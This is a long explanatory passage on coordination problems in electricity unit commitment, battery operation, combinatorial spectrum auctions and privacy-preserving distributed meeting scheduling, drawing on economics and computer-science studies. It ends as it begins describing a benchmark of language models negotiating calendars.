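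The plants in this model are identical, so it can't show what happens when a costlier plant runs in place of a cheaper one. *A computationally efficient approach to optimizing offers in centrally committed electricity markets* (Jiang and Sioshansi, 2024) allows costs to differ and covers several hours, but lets only one owner act strategically. In its examples, that owner makes about the same profit under self-commitment as under central commitment, but the total cost of running the power system can be higher under self-commitment.

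Colombia's electricity market moved from self-commitment to central commitment in 2009. Duggan and Sioshansi cite a statistical study which found that production became more efficient after the change. But prices were higher than they would have been without it, so the efficiency gain apparently didn't reach customers. One possible reason for the higher prices is that firms found it easier to use their market power.

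### Coal plants that run regardless of price

US grid operators usually let owners decide for themselves to run a plant, which is called self-commitment. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Like natural gas, coal in the Southwest Power Pool is cycled* (2018), a self-committed plant runs whether or not the market price covers its costs. In 2017, self-committed plants produced 82% of the coal power in the Southwest Power Pool. Owners may do this to avoid the cost of restarting, to use up fuel they have contracted to buy, or because a plant needs more notice than the market gives.

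Estimates of the resulting loss differ widely. The highest of the three discussed here comes from *Used, But How Useful?* (Daniel, Sattler and colleagues, 2020), published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. It puts the cost to customers in MISO, a market that stretches from Minnesota to Louisiana, at $350 million in 2018, about 2% of the cost of delivered electricity.

They first modelled the cheapest way to meet demand, and 121 coal units produced less in the model than they had in reality. They then reran the model with those units forced to stay on all year, and compared the result with a run in which owners committed almost none of them. This method attributes all of the units' extra output to self-commitment, even if something else caused some of it. It also keeps a unit on all year even if its owner ran it at a loss for only part of the year.

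Potomac Economics' *A Review of the Commitment and Dispatch of Coal Generators in MISO* (2020) reached a much lower figure. Potomac monitors the MISO market and had the plants' actual costs. It looked at each decision to start a coal plant or keep it on, and counted a loss as inefficient only if shutting down would have been better. It may be right, for example, to keep a plant on over a weekend at a loss of $20,000 if restarting it on Monday would cost $50,000. By this test, inefficient losses were $84 million in total from 2016 to 2018, and $50 million in 2019.

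Restart costs explain only part of the gap. Even if every loss-making day counted as a mistake, the total for 2016 to 2018 would be $314 million, or about $105 million a year. The Union's figure should have been the smaller one, because it measured savings for the whole system, while the other study measured plant owners' losses, and the plants that would replace coal generally cost at least the market price to run.

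A more important difference may be how long a plant could stay off in each analysis. Potomac tested for each day whether a plant should stay on until the next. Daniel and colleagues argue that a plant which loses money for months should close for the whole season and avoid repeated start-up costs. They put the excess cost of one Louisiana plant, Dolet Hills, at $116 million in 2018. The owner calculated that closing it for nine months of the year would save customers $85 million. That is about as much as Potomac found for all the region's coal plants over three years, so its daily test probably misses some of the loss. Potomac itself recommends that more utilities consider seasonal closures.

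### A joint plan that looks only one day ahead

The monitors in SPP tested central commitment more directly by rerunning the market's software for one week of each month from September 2018 to August 2019. When they let the software decide when every plant would run, production costs rose by 8%. The owners had been planning further ahead than the software, which committed plants only for the next day and so couldn't make good use of coal plants that take longer than that to start.

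The monitors then shortened the longest start-up times to 12 hours, to imitate software that plans an extra day ahead. Production costs were about 0.5% lower than with self-commitment, a saving of $1,750 an hour. This estimate is probably optimistic, since a real two-day plan would depend on less accurate forecasts. The Southwest Power Pool Market Monitoring Unit nevertheless recommended adding a day to the planning period. Potomac Economics disagreed that MISO needed the extra day. It found that owners there could manage well by offering their plants in the existing daily market.

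### Owners who don't bear their losses

The New England simulation assumes that every owner maximises profit, but many owners of US coal plants don't. State regulators set the prices of the utilities that supply about half of the electricity in the markets run by system operators. These utilities can often recover their fuel costs from customers even when the market price doesn't cover them.

Merchant owners, who depend on the market for their income, behave differently. In 2019 they let the operator decide 98% of their coal plants' starts in MISO, and none of their starts lost money, compared with 18% of the regulated utilities' starts. Five utilities accounted for almost 80% of that year's inefficient losses, and many of the others did nearly as well as the merchants. Much of the loss from self-commitment in MISO therefore seems to come from weak incentives to avoid losses, rather than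 from profit-seeking owners failing to coordinate.

This also explains why self-commitment raised prices in the New England simulation but lowers them in these markets. The simulated owners run their plants only if the price covers their start-up costs. A utility that runs its plants regardless adds electricity to the market, which lowers the price. With central commitment, prices rose by about 7% in SPP (in the run with shorter start-up times) and 2.4% in the Union's model of MISO.

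Profit-seeking owners can have reasons to commit their own plants too. *Auction designs to increase incentive compatibility and reduce self-scheduling in electricity markets* (Byers and Eldridge, 2023) describes five identical plants, of which the operator needs only four. Each of the four makes $250, and the fifth makes nothing. The fifth plant's owner can ensure that it runs by self-committing, but if all five owners do so, the price collapses and each loses $125. When simulated owners learned by trial and error, four ended up committing their own plants and one left the decision to the operator.

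Byers and Eldridge then simulated a summer day in a system of about 1,000 plants. As the owners learned when to commit their plants themselves instead of leaving the decision to the operator, their profits rose by 4.4% and customers' costs by about 2%, while production costs hardly changed. Under a different way of calculating prices, which reduces the profit an owner gives up by following the operator's schedule, the owners gained almost nothing by committing their plants themselves.

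### Batteries that hold back

The interests of large batteries' owners can also conflict with the group's, even though batteries have no start-up costs. Owners profit by buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive, but this trading narrows the price difference they profit from.

Suppose a region needs 10 gigawatts for an hour at noon and 14 gigawatts for an hour in the evening, and that the price rises by $10 for every gigawatt that the power stations produce. The noon price is then $100 per megawatt-hour and the evening price $140. If a battery moves x gigawatt-hours from noon to evening, it saves the power stations

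10·(4x − x²) thousand dollars.

The saving is highest at x = 2, where it is $40,000 and both prices are $120. But the battery earns nothing when the prices are equal. Its profit is x·(40 − 20x) thousand dollars, which is highest at x = 1. A profit-maximising owner therefore moves half as much electricity and saves the power stations only $30,000.

The best plan saves 4/3 times as much as the profit-maximising battery does. Anunrojwong, Balseiro and colleagues (2024) call this ratio a price of anarchy in *Battery Operations in Electricity Markets*, but it compares savings, while the price of anarchy for roads usually compares total costs. In this example, total production costs are only 0.7% higher with the profit-maximising battery than with the best plan.

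Anunrojwong and colleagues proved that for a single battery the ratio lies between 9/8 and 4/3, however demand varies over the day. It can be lower than 4/3 because US markets trade electricity twice, once the day before and again in real time. In the example, if all the power stations can adjust their output in real time, the owner does best by moving two-thirds of a gigawatt-hour in each market. The total of 4/3 gigawatt-hours saves about $35,600, which gives a ratio of 9/8.

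The proof assumes that prices rise in a straight line with production and that power stations offer power at its true cost. It leaves out start-up costs, so it doesn't cover the losses from unit commitment. Using 2024 data, the researchers estimated the ratio for a single battery at 1.18 in California and 1.27 in Texas. Their main conclusions changed little when they allowed for curved supply and limits on battery size.

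They also found that rules against strategic behaviour can backfire. Battery owners with market power tend to delay some sales until the real-time market, but if a regulator requires each battery's expected real-time sales to be zero, owners hold back more electricity overall and production costs rise. Subsidising sales can lower production costs, but never by more than the subsidy.

Competition works better. With n identical batteries, the ratio is at most

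1 + 1/(n(n + 2)),

which is 1.125 for two batteries and about 1.03 for five. Each owner still holds back, but it loses sales to the others when it does. For five batteries, the estimates are 1.008 in California and 1.019 in Texas.

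## Selling radio licences whose values depend on one another

The operator of a power market needs at most a few dozen numbers about each plant. A government that sells radio licences may need far more from each buyer, because a licence's value to a phone company can depend on which other licences the company gets. Licences for two neighbouring regions may be worth more together than apart, since customers keep their signal when they cross the border. Two licences for the same city may be worth less together if the company needs only one.

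A company interested in m licences therefore has to consider every bundle it might win. Each licence is either in a bundle or out of it, so there are 2^m − 1 non-empty bundles. Three licences make 7 bundles, and 20 make 1,048,575.

### Winning half of a pair

Suppose a government sells one licence for the east of a country and one for the west. A national company would pay $10 million for the pair but has no use for either licence alone. A local company values the eastern licence at $4 million. Another local company values the western licence at either $3 million or $11 million, and nobody else knows which.

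The government sells the eastern licence first, and the price rises until only one bidder is left. The national company can win it for about $4 million. If the western company values the second licence at $3 million, the national company wins that one too and comes out $3 million ahead. If the western company values it at $11 million, the national company drops out at $10 million and is left with a useless licence that cost it $4 million. Auction theorists call this the exposure problem.

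| | Western licence worth $3m to the local company | Western licence worth $11m to the local company |
|---|---|---|
| **Best joint allocation** | $10m | $15m |
| **Separate sales, national company bids** | $10m | $11m |
| **Separate sales, national company stays out** | $7m | $15m |

The table shows the total value of the licences to the companies that end up with them. If both cases are equally likely, the national company would lose an average of $500,000 by bidding, so it stays out. The average total value is then $11 million, compared with $12.5 million under the best joint allocation.

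In a joint auction, the national company can bid $10 million for the pair and nothing for either licence alone. The auctioneer compares every possible allocation and picks the one with the highest total bids, so the company gets both licences or pays nothing.

### Charging each winner for the harm to others

The auctioneer can only find the best allocation if the bids are honest, and bidders have the same temptation to mislead as power station owners who misstate their costs. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, named after three economists, removes it with a payment rule. Each winner pays

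(the most the other bidders could get in total if this bidder were absent) − (what the other bidders get in the chosen allocation).

This is the bidder's externality, so the payment works like the road toll that charges drivers for the delay they cause.

When the western company's value is $3 million, the national company wins both licences and pays $7 million, the total value the local companies would have received without it. When the western company's value is $11 million, the two local companies win. The western company pays $6 million, because its participation reduces the total value the others receive from $10 million to $4 million. The eastern company pays nothing, because the others receive $11 million in value whether or not it takes part.

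Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, prove that honest bids are always optimal under this rule. Let v_i(x) be bidder i's true value for allocation x, let b_j(x) be the value that bidder j reports, and let A_i be the first term of the payment. Bidder i's utility is its value minus its payment:

v_i(x) + Σ_{j≠i} b_j(x) − A_i.

Bidder i can't change A_i, which depends only on the other bids. The auctioneer chooses x to maximise b_i(x) + Σ_{j≠i} b_j(x). If bidder i reports its true values, this also maximises bidder i's own utility, so a false report can't increase that utility, whatever the others bid. In the example, the western company pays $6 million whether it bids $7 million or $50 million.

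### Why sellers rarely use it

Ausubel and Milgrom report that sellers rarely use the VCG auction for several different items. One reason is low revenue. When the western company bids $11 million, the government collects $6 million, although the national company offered $10 million. If the eastern company did not bid, the western company would pay $10 million, so the extra bidder costs the government $4 million. In Ausubel and Milgrom's own example, three bidders are each willing to pay $2 billion and the government collects nothing.

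The auction is also open to collusion, even by bidders who ought to lose. Suppose the western company's value is $3 million, and the two local companies agree to bid $10 million each. They win both licences. Neither appears to cost the others anything, because the best total for the rest would still be $10 million if either one were absent. So both pay zero, and the licences go to companies that together value them at $7 million instead of $10 million. A single company could do the same by registering under two names.

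Neither problem arises if the licences are substitutes for every bidder, meaning that a higher price for one licence never makes a bidder want less of another. But this condition rules out bidders who need a pair of licences, and they are the main reason for holding a joint auction. Changing the payment rule can't help much either, because under weak assumptions VCG is the only sealed-bid auction that always finds the best allocation, makes honest bidding optimal whatever others do, and charges losers nothing.

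Bidders also have to disclose their value for every bundle, and they may fear that someone will use the information against them later. Ausubel and Milgrom note that the public has sometimes been outraged to learn that a winner paid far less than its stated maximum. (Encryption can now hide the bids.)

Finally, the auctioneer has to find the exact best allocation, then find it again with each winner left out. Each payment is a small difference between two large totals. If the totals are $1,000 million and $999 million, the winner should pay $1 million. If a computer only gets within 1% of the first total, the payment could be wrong by $10 million, and bidding honestly may no longer be the best strategy.

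### How much bidders have to say

Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that an auctioneer cannot guarantee finding the best allocation by asking a few questions instead of asking for every value. With two bidders and m licences, any method that always finds the best allocation sometimes requires communicating at least 2^m − 1 numbers, as many as a complete list of one bidder's values. This is true even if both bidders are honest.

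The argument relies on bidders whose values mirror each other.

1. Let v(T) be bidder 1's value for bundle T. Give bidder 2 mirror values, so that whenever bidder 1 gets T, the rest is worth v(all) − v(T) to bidder 2. Every way of dividing the licences then has the same total, v(all).
2. Suppose two different lists of values, v and w, lead to exactly the same conversation when each is paired with its own mirror. Each bidder's answers depend only on its own values and on what it has heard. So v paired with the mirror of w leads to this conversation too, and so does w paired with the mirror of v. All of them end with bidder 1 getting the same bundle, S.
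3. When v meets the mirror of w, the total is v(T) + w(all) − w(T). Since S is the best choice, v(S) − w(S) is at least as large as v(T) − w(T) for every T. When w meets the mirror of v, the same reasoning shows that it is at most as large.
4. So v(T) − w(T) is the same for every bundle. It is zero for the empty bundle, which means that v and w are the same list after all.

Every possible list therefore needs its own conversation, and the conversation has to carry as much information as the list.

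Settling for a rough answer doesn't help much. With two bidders, selling all the licences as a single lot to the higher bidder always achieves at least half of the best possible total value. Nisan and Segal show that guaranteeing more than half for 40 licences could require the bidders to send about 16 gigabytes of data, which would take a typist 164 years.

These are worst-case results, in which the method must work for any values the bidders might have, as long as an extra licence never makes a bundle worth less. Real companies' values have patterns, such as a preference for neighbouring regions. If the licences are substitutes for every bidder, one price per licence is enough, and an auctioneer can find those prices with a manageable number of questions. If the licences are identical, the bidders can get close to the highest total value with very short messages. Nisan and Segal also prove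 that the average communication needed is enormous for some probability distributions over values, but they don't claim those distributions are realistic.

### Prices as a summary of what people know

Many auctions avoid asking bidders for their values. The auctioneer posts prices, each bidder names the bundle it would buy at those prices, and the auctioneer adjusts them. The economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) made the classic argument for relying on prices. It held that no central planner could collect everything that people know about "the particular circumstances of time and place". But if a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why it became scarce.

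Nisan and Segal's result partly supports Hayek. They prove that any method that finds the best allocation must also reveal prices at which every bidder is content with its own bundle. Segal describes this as a formal version of Hayek's insight.

However, one price per licence may not be enough. Suppose the national company still values the pair at $10 million, and its only rival would pay $7 million for either licence but needs just one. The licences are worth most if the national company gets both. The rival will buy one unless each costs at least $7 million, but then the pair costs at least $14 million and the national company won't buy it. The auctioneer needs a separate price for the pair, such as $9 million.

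With 40 licences there are about a trillion bundles, and in the worst case each needs its own price, which may also differ between bidders. The prices then contain as much information as the values they were supposed to summarise, so the bound still applies to an auction in which bidders only respond to prices. Hayek's example of tin avoids this problem because one tonne is as good as another, so a single price is enough. Hayek also thought it remarkable enough that prices moved people in the right direction, and didn't claim that they produced an exact optimum.

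### Buying back television channels

The largest test of joint allocation came in 2016 and 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) bought frequencies from television stations and sold them to phone companies. Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal helped design this "incentive auction" and describe it in *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation* (2017).

An example with three stations in a row shows why private deals would probably have failed. The northern and southern stations both use channel 4. The central station would interfere with either of them, so it uses channel 3. Suppose channel 4 is worth $20 million to a phone company, and staying on air is worth $5 million to the northern station, $4 million to the southern one and $8 million to the central one. The phone company needs both the northern and the southern station to leave. The northern owner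 can hold out for almost $16 million, because that is what remains if the southern owner accepts $4 million. The southern owner can hold out for almost $15 million for the same reason. If both do so, they ask for almost $31 million in total, which is more than the channel is worth to the phone company.

Congress weakened these holdouts in 2012 by guaranteeing each station a channel, though not necessarily its current one. If the northern and southern owners ask for too much, the FCC can now pay the central station to close and move the other two to channel 3. That is also the best plan in this example, because it loses $8 million of broadcasting value instead of $9 million.

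The FCC had to consider 2,993 stations across the United States and Canada, most of which needed a place on one of the 29 or more remaining channels. The number of conceivable assignments has more than 4,300 digits. To make the problem manageable, the FCC ruled that no single station could disrupt reception for more than 0.5% of another's audience. That reduced interference to 2.7 million constraints of the form "if station A is on this channel, station B can't be on that one".

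Still, the designers couldn't compute the best national plan even with weeks on powerful computers, which ruled out the VCG auction. When they tried approximate solutions, a station's payment could differ from the correct one by several orders of magnitude.

### Stay or leave

The FCC used a simpler procedure. It offered each station a high price for going off the air and then lowered the offer step by step. (Some stations could also accept less money to move to a less desirable band.) After each cut, the owner could stay in the auction or leave it for good and keep broadcasting. If the remaining channels no longer had room for a station, its price stopped falling and the FCC paid the owner that amount.

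An owner of a single station just has to leave the auction when the offer drops below what staying on air is worth to them. This is the best strategy whatever the others do, and the owner can see that without understanding or trusting the FCC's computations. *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* points out that such auctions also keep winners' values private, since a station that sells never reveals how much less it would have taken.

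The procedure doesn't always find the best plan. If the FCC offers the three stations in the example the same price, the central station leaves first, at $8 million. The other two no longer fit, so the FCC pays $8 million for each. If it instead always offers the central station 1.7 times as much as the others, the northern station leaves first, at $5 million, and the FCC buys the central one for $8.5 million. In the real auction, the FCC offered more to stations that reached more people or conflicted with more neighbours.

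### Checking that the stations fit

Before lowering any station's price, the FCC had to check that it could still find a channel for that station if the owner left the auction. *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown, 2017) describes SATFC, the program that did this. An auction could require tens of thousands of checks, one after another, with about a minute for each. No known method solves this kind of problem quickly in every case.

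SATFC didn't have to be fast in every case, because all the checks involved the same stations and constraints. It also started each check from a working assignment for the stations that had already left. The FCC supplied practice problems from auctions it had simulated, and Newman and colleagues used a computer to search designs with 191 adjustable settings for those that solved the problems best. The search produced eight algorithms that run side by side. On nontrivial problems, SATFC found an answer within a minute 96% of the time, compared with about 80% for the best existing program. If it ran out of time, the FCC assumed the station didn't fit and froze its price, which could make the auction more expensive but never left a station without a channel.

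To measure how much value the procedure lost, Newman and colleagues simulated auctions with 218 stations around New York, few enough to compute the best plan exactly. On average, the procedure sacrificed 4.8% more broadcasting value than the best plan, and the FCC paid 24% less than under VCG. In national simulations, replacing SATFC with a crude check that never moved other stations made the auction cost about 3.5 times as much. Nobody knows how far the result for the whole country was from the best plan.

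### Four attempts at a deal

The FCC first tried to clear 126 megahertz of spectrum. Each time the stations' total price exceeded what phone companies would pay, it tried again with a smaller target. *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025) gives the amounts.

| Spectrum to clear | Stations' total price | Phone companies' offers |
|---|---|---|
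| **126 MHz** | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| **114 MHz** | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| **108 MHz** | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| **84 MHz** | $10.1 billion | $19.6 billion |

175 stations gave up their licences, and more than $7 billion went to the US Treasury. Phone companies paid almost twice what the broadcasters accepted, which is good evidence that the spectrum moved to a more valuable use. But viewers who lost a channel could not bid in the auction.

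### Owners with several stations

The argument for honest bidding assumes that each owner has one station. But many owners had more than one, and before the auction private equity firms bought stations, often several in the same area. An owner with several stations can gain by keeping one out of the auction to raise the price it gets for the others, much as the owner of a large battery gains by holding back electricity.

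Doraszelski and colleagues give an example with three stations, only one of which can stay on the air. Staying on the air is worth 100 and 300 to two stations with the same owner, and 500 to a third station with a different owner. The price the FCC offers starts at 900 and falls. If both owners bid honestly, the third station leaves the auction at 500 and the FCC buys the other two for 500 each, which gives their owner a profit of 600. If that owner instead withdraws the station worth 300 at the start, the FCC has to buy the remaining two for 900 each. The owner makes a profit of 800 from one sale, and the FCC pays 1,800 instead of 1,000. The country also loses stations worth 600 instead of 400.

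Doraszelski and colleagues estimated the value of every eligible station and simulated the auction with and without strategic bidding. Such bidding raised total payments by 13.5% when the target was 84 megahertz and by 42.4% when it was 126. Owners with a single station gained almost as much as the strategic owners. A rule that stopped owners from withdrawing only their less valuable stations would have removed 71 to 89% of the increase.

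The private equity firms' behaviour fits this account. In the auction, they sold 40% of the stations they had bought, usually at a substantial profit, and they sold another 54% soon afterwards at a loss. The percentages for the whole auction are less certain, because the simulations assume that all 2,194 eligible stations took part, when only 1,029 did. Doraszelski and colleagues think the true effect was probably larger than they estimated, because the simulations predicted much lower payments than the FCC made.

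### Learning what bidders want

Each broadcaster in the incentive auction only had to compare one price with one value. Bidding for bundles of licences is harder, and auctions that post prices in rounds can take weeks. A Canadian spectrum auction in 2014 took 108 rounds over 22 business days, according to *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

That paper trains a program called FastCombo to choose which prices to post next. If an auctioneer posts the prices most likely to end the auction at once and the auction continues, those prices may have ruled out only one possible set of values. Better-chosen prices can rule out half of the possible sets. With 1,024 possibilities, the first approach could take over a thousand rounds of prices, while halving takes ten.

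Outside such constructed cases, the advantage is less clear. In tests on four types of simulated auction, a Bayesian method needed fewer questions on average than FastCombo in three, counting only auctions that every method completed. FastCombo did reduce the computing required. It is still unknown whether FastCombo would save questions more broadly or work for large spectrum auctions.

Language models can also spare bidders some of the work. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025) uses them as proxies that learn what a bidder wants, and *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) applies them to allocating bundles more generally. Nisan and Segal's bound still applies to all these methods. The methods can ask fewer questions when bidders' values follow patterns the program has learned, but a company with unusual needs may have to answer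 many more or risk getting the wrong bundle.

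## Scheduling meetings without showing the whole calendar

Phone companies may have business reasons to hide what a licence is worth to them. People who schedule meetings have more personal reasons to hide their calendars, which can reveal a medical appointment or a job interview. But a group can find the best time only if somebody learns when its members are free and what each would have to give up. Researchers have used meeting scheduling to measure how much computing a joint plan takes and how much private information it exposes.

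### Counting the schedules

Computer scientists treat meeting scheduling as a distributed constraint optimisation problem, or DCOP. A DCOP has four parts:

- agents, such as the software assistants of the people involved
- variables, each controlled by one agent, such as the slot in which that agent writes a meeting
- a list of possible values for each variable, such as 16 time slots
- constraints, each of which assigns a cost to every combination of values of the variables it covers.

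The aim is to choose all the values so that the total penalty is as low as possible. One constraint might add a prohibitively large penalty if two people put the same meeting in different slots. Another might add a penalty of 2 if a meeting displaces a trip to the bank.

Suppose five people have to fit in five meetings with three participants each. Any two of these meetings have at least one participant in common, so they can't take place at the same time. With 16 slots, the first meeting can go in any of 16, the second in any of the other 15, and so on, which gives

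16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 = 524,160

possible schedules. In general, M meetings in T slots give T!/(T − M)!. For ten meetings in 16 slots that is about 29 billion. A computer that checks a million schedules a second would need half a second for the five meetings and eight hours for the ten.

### Why exact methods get expensive

Some methods are better than checking every schedule, but DCOPs are NP-hard. A fast method for all DCOPs would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions can be checked fast, including many that people have tried for decades to solve fast without success. "Fast" here means that the running time grows like a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square, instead of multiplying with each added meeting.

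Colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match is an NP-hard problem, and it can be restated as a scheduling problem. Each country becomes a meeting, the meetings of neighbouring countries share a participant, and the three colours become three time slots. A timetable without clashes then gives a valid colouring, so anyone who could quickly solve every scheduling problem could also quickly colour every map that can be coloured this way. However, NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, and many real problems are easier. New England's electricity operator faces far more combinations and still gets very close to the best plan.

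Zivan (2008), in *Anytime Local Search for Distributed Constraint Optimization*, points out that exact methods must cover the whole search space to prove that a solution is the best, which limits them to relatively small problems.

DPOP, a widely used exact method, can require large messages. It arranges the variables in a tree. Starting from the bottom, each agent tells the one above it the lowest cost its branch can achieve for every combination of values of the higher variables that affect the branch. The agent at the top then picks its best value, and the decisions travel back down. *Solving Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems Using Logic Programming* proves for one version of this method that the number of messages grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

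The messages can be enormous, though. In the same 2017 paper, the limit on their size is d^w, where d is the number of values per variable and w is the largest number of higher variables that affect any one branch. With 16 slots, a message about one such variable holds 16 numbers, and a message about five holds more than a million.

Other methods search instead of compiling tables. In distributed branch and bound, each agent adds its choice to a partial schedule and passes it on, and the agents backtrack whenever its cost reaches that of the best full schedule so far. This takes little memory, but the agents may have to try a large share of the combinations. ADOPT, which lets agents search at the same time, also needs little memory, but a faster version sent very large numbers of messages in tests.

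For larger problems, researchers often use local search, in which agents start with any schedule and improve it step by step. The survey *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications* (2016) describes such methods as trading the guarantee of an optimal solution for a shorter running time.

### When a personal gain is also a group gain

In a standard DCOP, everyone involved in a constraint bears the same cost from it. *Asymmetric Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (Grinshpoun, Grubshtein and colleagues, 2013) explains why self-interest then does no harm. When an agent changes its variable, only the constraints that cover that variable change in cost. The agent bears the full cost of each, so its own cost changes by the same amount as the total. If agents move one at a time, every selfish improvement lowers the total, and the process must stop, as it does for drivers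 in Rosenthal's argument. It may stop short of the best solution, as in the climbing game.

Meetings rarely work like this, because an early start may suit one participant and disrupt another's morning. *Local search for Distributed Asymmetric Optimization* (Grubshtein, Zivan and colleagues, 2010) gives a small example of how unequal costs can affect the outcome. Agent 1 chooses a or b, agent 2 chooses x or y, and the table shows their costs, with agent 1's first.

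| | Agent 2: x | Agent 2: y |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a** | 3, 4 | 6, 1 |
| **Agent 1: b** | 7, 2 | 5, 8 |

Suppose they start at a and x, for a total cost of 7. Agent 2 switches to y, which lowers its cost from 4 to 1. Agent 1 then switches to b, which lowers its own cost by 1 but raises agent 2's by 7, bringing the total to 13. Agent 2 goes back to x, then agent 1 goes back to a, and the cycle can repeat forever, at an average total of 9. The only equilibrium is randomised, and its expected total is about 8.7, or 25% above the best total.

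Researchers can fit unequal costs into the standard form by giving each agent copies of its neighbours' variables and adding a heavy penalty if a copy differs from the original. But this turned a typical problem with 10 variables into one with 46, and none of the standard exact methods that Grinshpoun and colleagues tried could finish problems of that size. The copies also make local search get stuck, because once they all match, changing any single variable triggers the penalty, and so every consistent schedule looks like the best one nearby.

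### Asking before moving

Agents can escape the cycle if they ask what a move would cost others. In one of the methods that Grinshpoun and colleagues designed, an agent proposes a move that would benefit it, and its neighbours reply with their costs. When agent 1 proposes switching from a to b, agent 2 replies that its cost would be 8, so agent 1 keeps a. Wherever the two agents start, they end with a total cost of 7, and neither has to reveal its whole table beforehand.

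In another method, agents reveal less. An agent tells a neighbour how much harm the neighbour's move would cause it only if that harm exceeds the gain the neighbour last announced. The neighbour counts that harm from then on. In a third method, agents report any harm, however small, which guarantees that they settle on a schedule.

The researchers tested these methods on three kinds of problem with 200 agents, using 500 random examples of each. The second method found the best solutions for all three kinds, although it isn't guaranteed to settle. All three methods revealed a small amount of information in the first few rounds and almost nothing afterwards. An older method, in which pairs of agents plan moves together, revealed most of the agents' costs and generally found worse solutions. So, at least on random problems, agents did better when they chose carefully what to disclose than when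 they disclosed a lot indiscriminately.

Finding exact solutions exposed more private information. On problems with ten agents, Grinshpoun and colleagues stopped the search as soon as any agent had learned more than a set share of that information. On easier problems, the agents still found the best solution when the limit was 60%, and the average loss of privacy was only about 10%. On harder problems, finding the best solution usually required some agent to learn everything.

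Keeping costs private until someone needs them also takes extra work. In one exact method, it increased computing steps by 30 to 40% and messages almost tenfold, compared with disclosing everything at the start.

### Measuring what a conversation gives away

Grinshpoun's team counted how much of each agent's cost information the others learned. A related measure looks at how much observers' beliefs change. Maheswaran, Pearce and colleagues, in *Valuations of Possible States (VPS)*, developed this approach for software assistants that work together on behalf of different people. In a simple version for calendars, an observer starts out thinking that each slot is equally likely to be busy or free. If b_k is the observer's later estimate of the probability that slot k is busy, the loss of privacy is

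VPS = Σ_k |b_k − 0.5|.

Suppose Ann tells Ben that she is free in slot 3, busy in slot 9 and could probably manage slot 12. Ben's estimates for these slots move from 0.5 to 0, 1 and 0.3, so Ann's loss is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.2. If she showed him all 16 slots, her loss would be 8.

Spreading the decision among many agents doesn't necessarily protect privacy. If four people send their whole calendars to a fifth, who picks the time, the total loss is 4 × 8 = 32. If all five negotiate and each reveals five slots to each of the other four, the total is 5 × 4 × 2.5 = 50. *Analysis of Privacy Loss in Distributed Constraint Optimization* reports that in earlier work with VPS, some distributed methods lost more privacy than purely centralised ones. But a total doesn't show how much each person learns, and many people would rather have several colleagues know a little than have one know everything.

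The measure also treats all slots alike, although some secrets matter more than others. *Distributed Constraint Problems for Utilitarian Agents with Privacy Concerns, Recast as POMDPs* (Savaux, Vion and colleagues, 2017) describes a professor and two students who want to meet at 8 am, 10 am or 2 pm. One student is busy at 10 because of a second job, and would lose $2,000 if this were revealed. The other can't make 8, and the professor can't make 2. No time suits all three, so they gain nothing from whatever they reveal while finding this out.

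An agent loses privacy as it searches for a meeting time, even if the search fails. In *Utilitarian Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, Savaux, Vion and colleagues (2016) note that travel and inconvenience count only for the plan the group finally accepts, while each proposal reveals private information as soon as an agent makes it. They therefore have agents weigh the loss of privacy before making a proposal.

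### Computing on hidden calendars

With cryptography, agents can work out a joint schedule without showing each other their calendars. A simple trick gives the idea. Ann wants to know what a slot would cost Ben and Cat together. She secretly sends Ben a random number, 620. Ben adds his cost of 3 and passes 623 to Cat, who adds her cost of 5 and passes 628 to Ann. Ann subtracts 620 and gets 8. Cat hasn't learned Ben's cost, and Ann doesn't know how the 8 divides between them. (Ann and Cat could work it out if they compared notes.)

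Léauté and Faltings (2013), in *Protecting Privacy through Distributed Computation in Multi-agent Decision Making*, built several versions of DPOP that use such techniques. As well as hiding calendars, these versions conceal, to varying degrees, who is taking part, who has to meet whom and which times the others end up with, because such details can give away secrets. For example, if a chief executive is arranging one meeting with a journalist and another with the head of a second company, the journalist could guess at a merger just from learning that the other executive is involved.

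Some leaks are unavoidable. If a meeting ends up at 3 pm, each participant learns that the others could make it. An observer can also infer how busy people are from a search method's running time, which depends on how hard the constraints are to satisfy. DPOP's running time doesn't depend on this, which is one reason Léauté and Faltings chose it.

The fastest version replaces names with codenames and masks costs with random numbers, but some information about calendars can still leak. The most secure version encrypts the entries so that agents can combine them without decrypting them, and decryption requires every agent's cooperation. This protects the calendars fully, but the agents have to work in a line instead of a tree, so each message covers more combinations. They also have to repeat the procedure for each variable.

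In tests, the researchers scheduled meetings between pairs of people from a group of three, with eight slots available. The most secure version could handle only four meetings within ten minutes. Four meetings would be trivial to schedule with open calendars, since there are only 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 possible schedules. The versions with random masks were 10 to 100 times faster and could handle six meetings. The simplest of them took only slightly longer than unprotected DPOP but sent about ten times as many messages.

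With eight slots, each extra variable that a message has to cover makes it eight times as long. Computers have become faster since 2013, but even one 64 times as fast could cover only two more variables in the same time. The tests also looked only for a schedule that everyone could attend. Finding the one with the lowest penalty takes longer, by a factor that grows at most in proportion to the highest penalty the agents have to allow for.

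### Language models with private calendars

Language models can negotiate in ordinary sentences and decide for themselves what to disclose. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well they do this. Each game has five agents, 16 slots and five meetings of three participants each, which arrive one after another. An agent sees only its own calendar, which contains errands, earlier meetings and some commitments it can't move.

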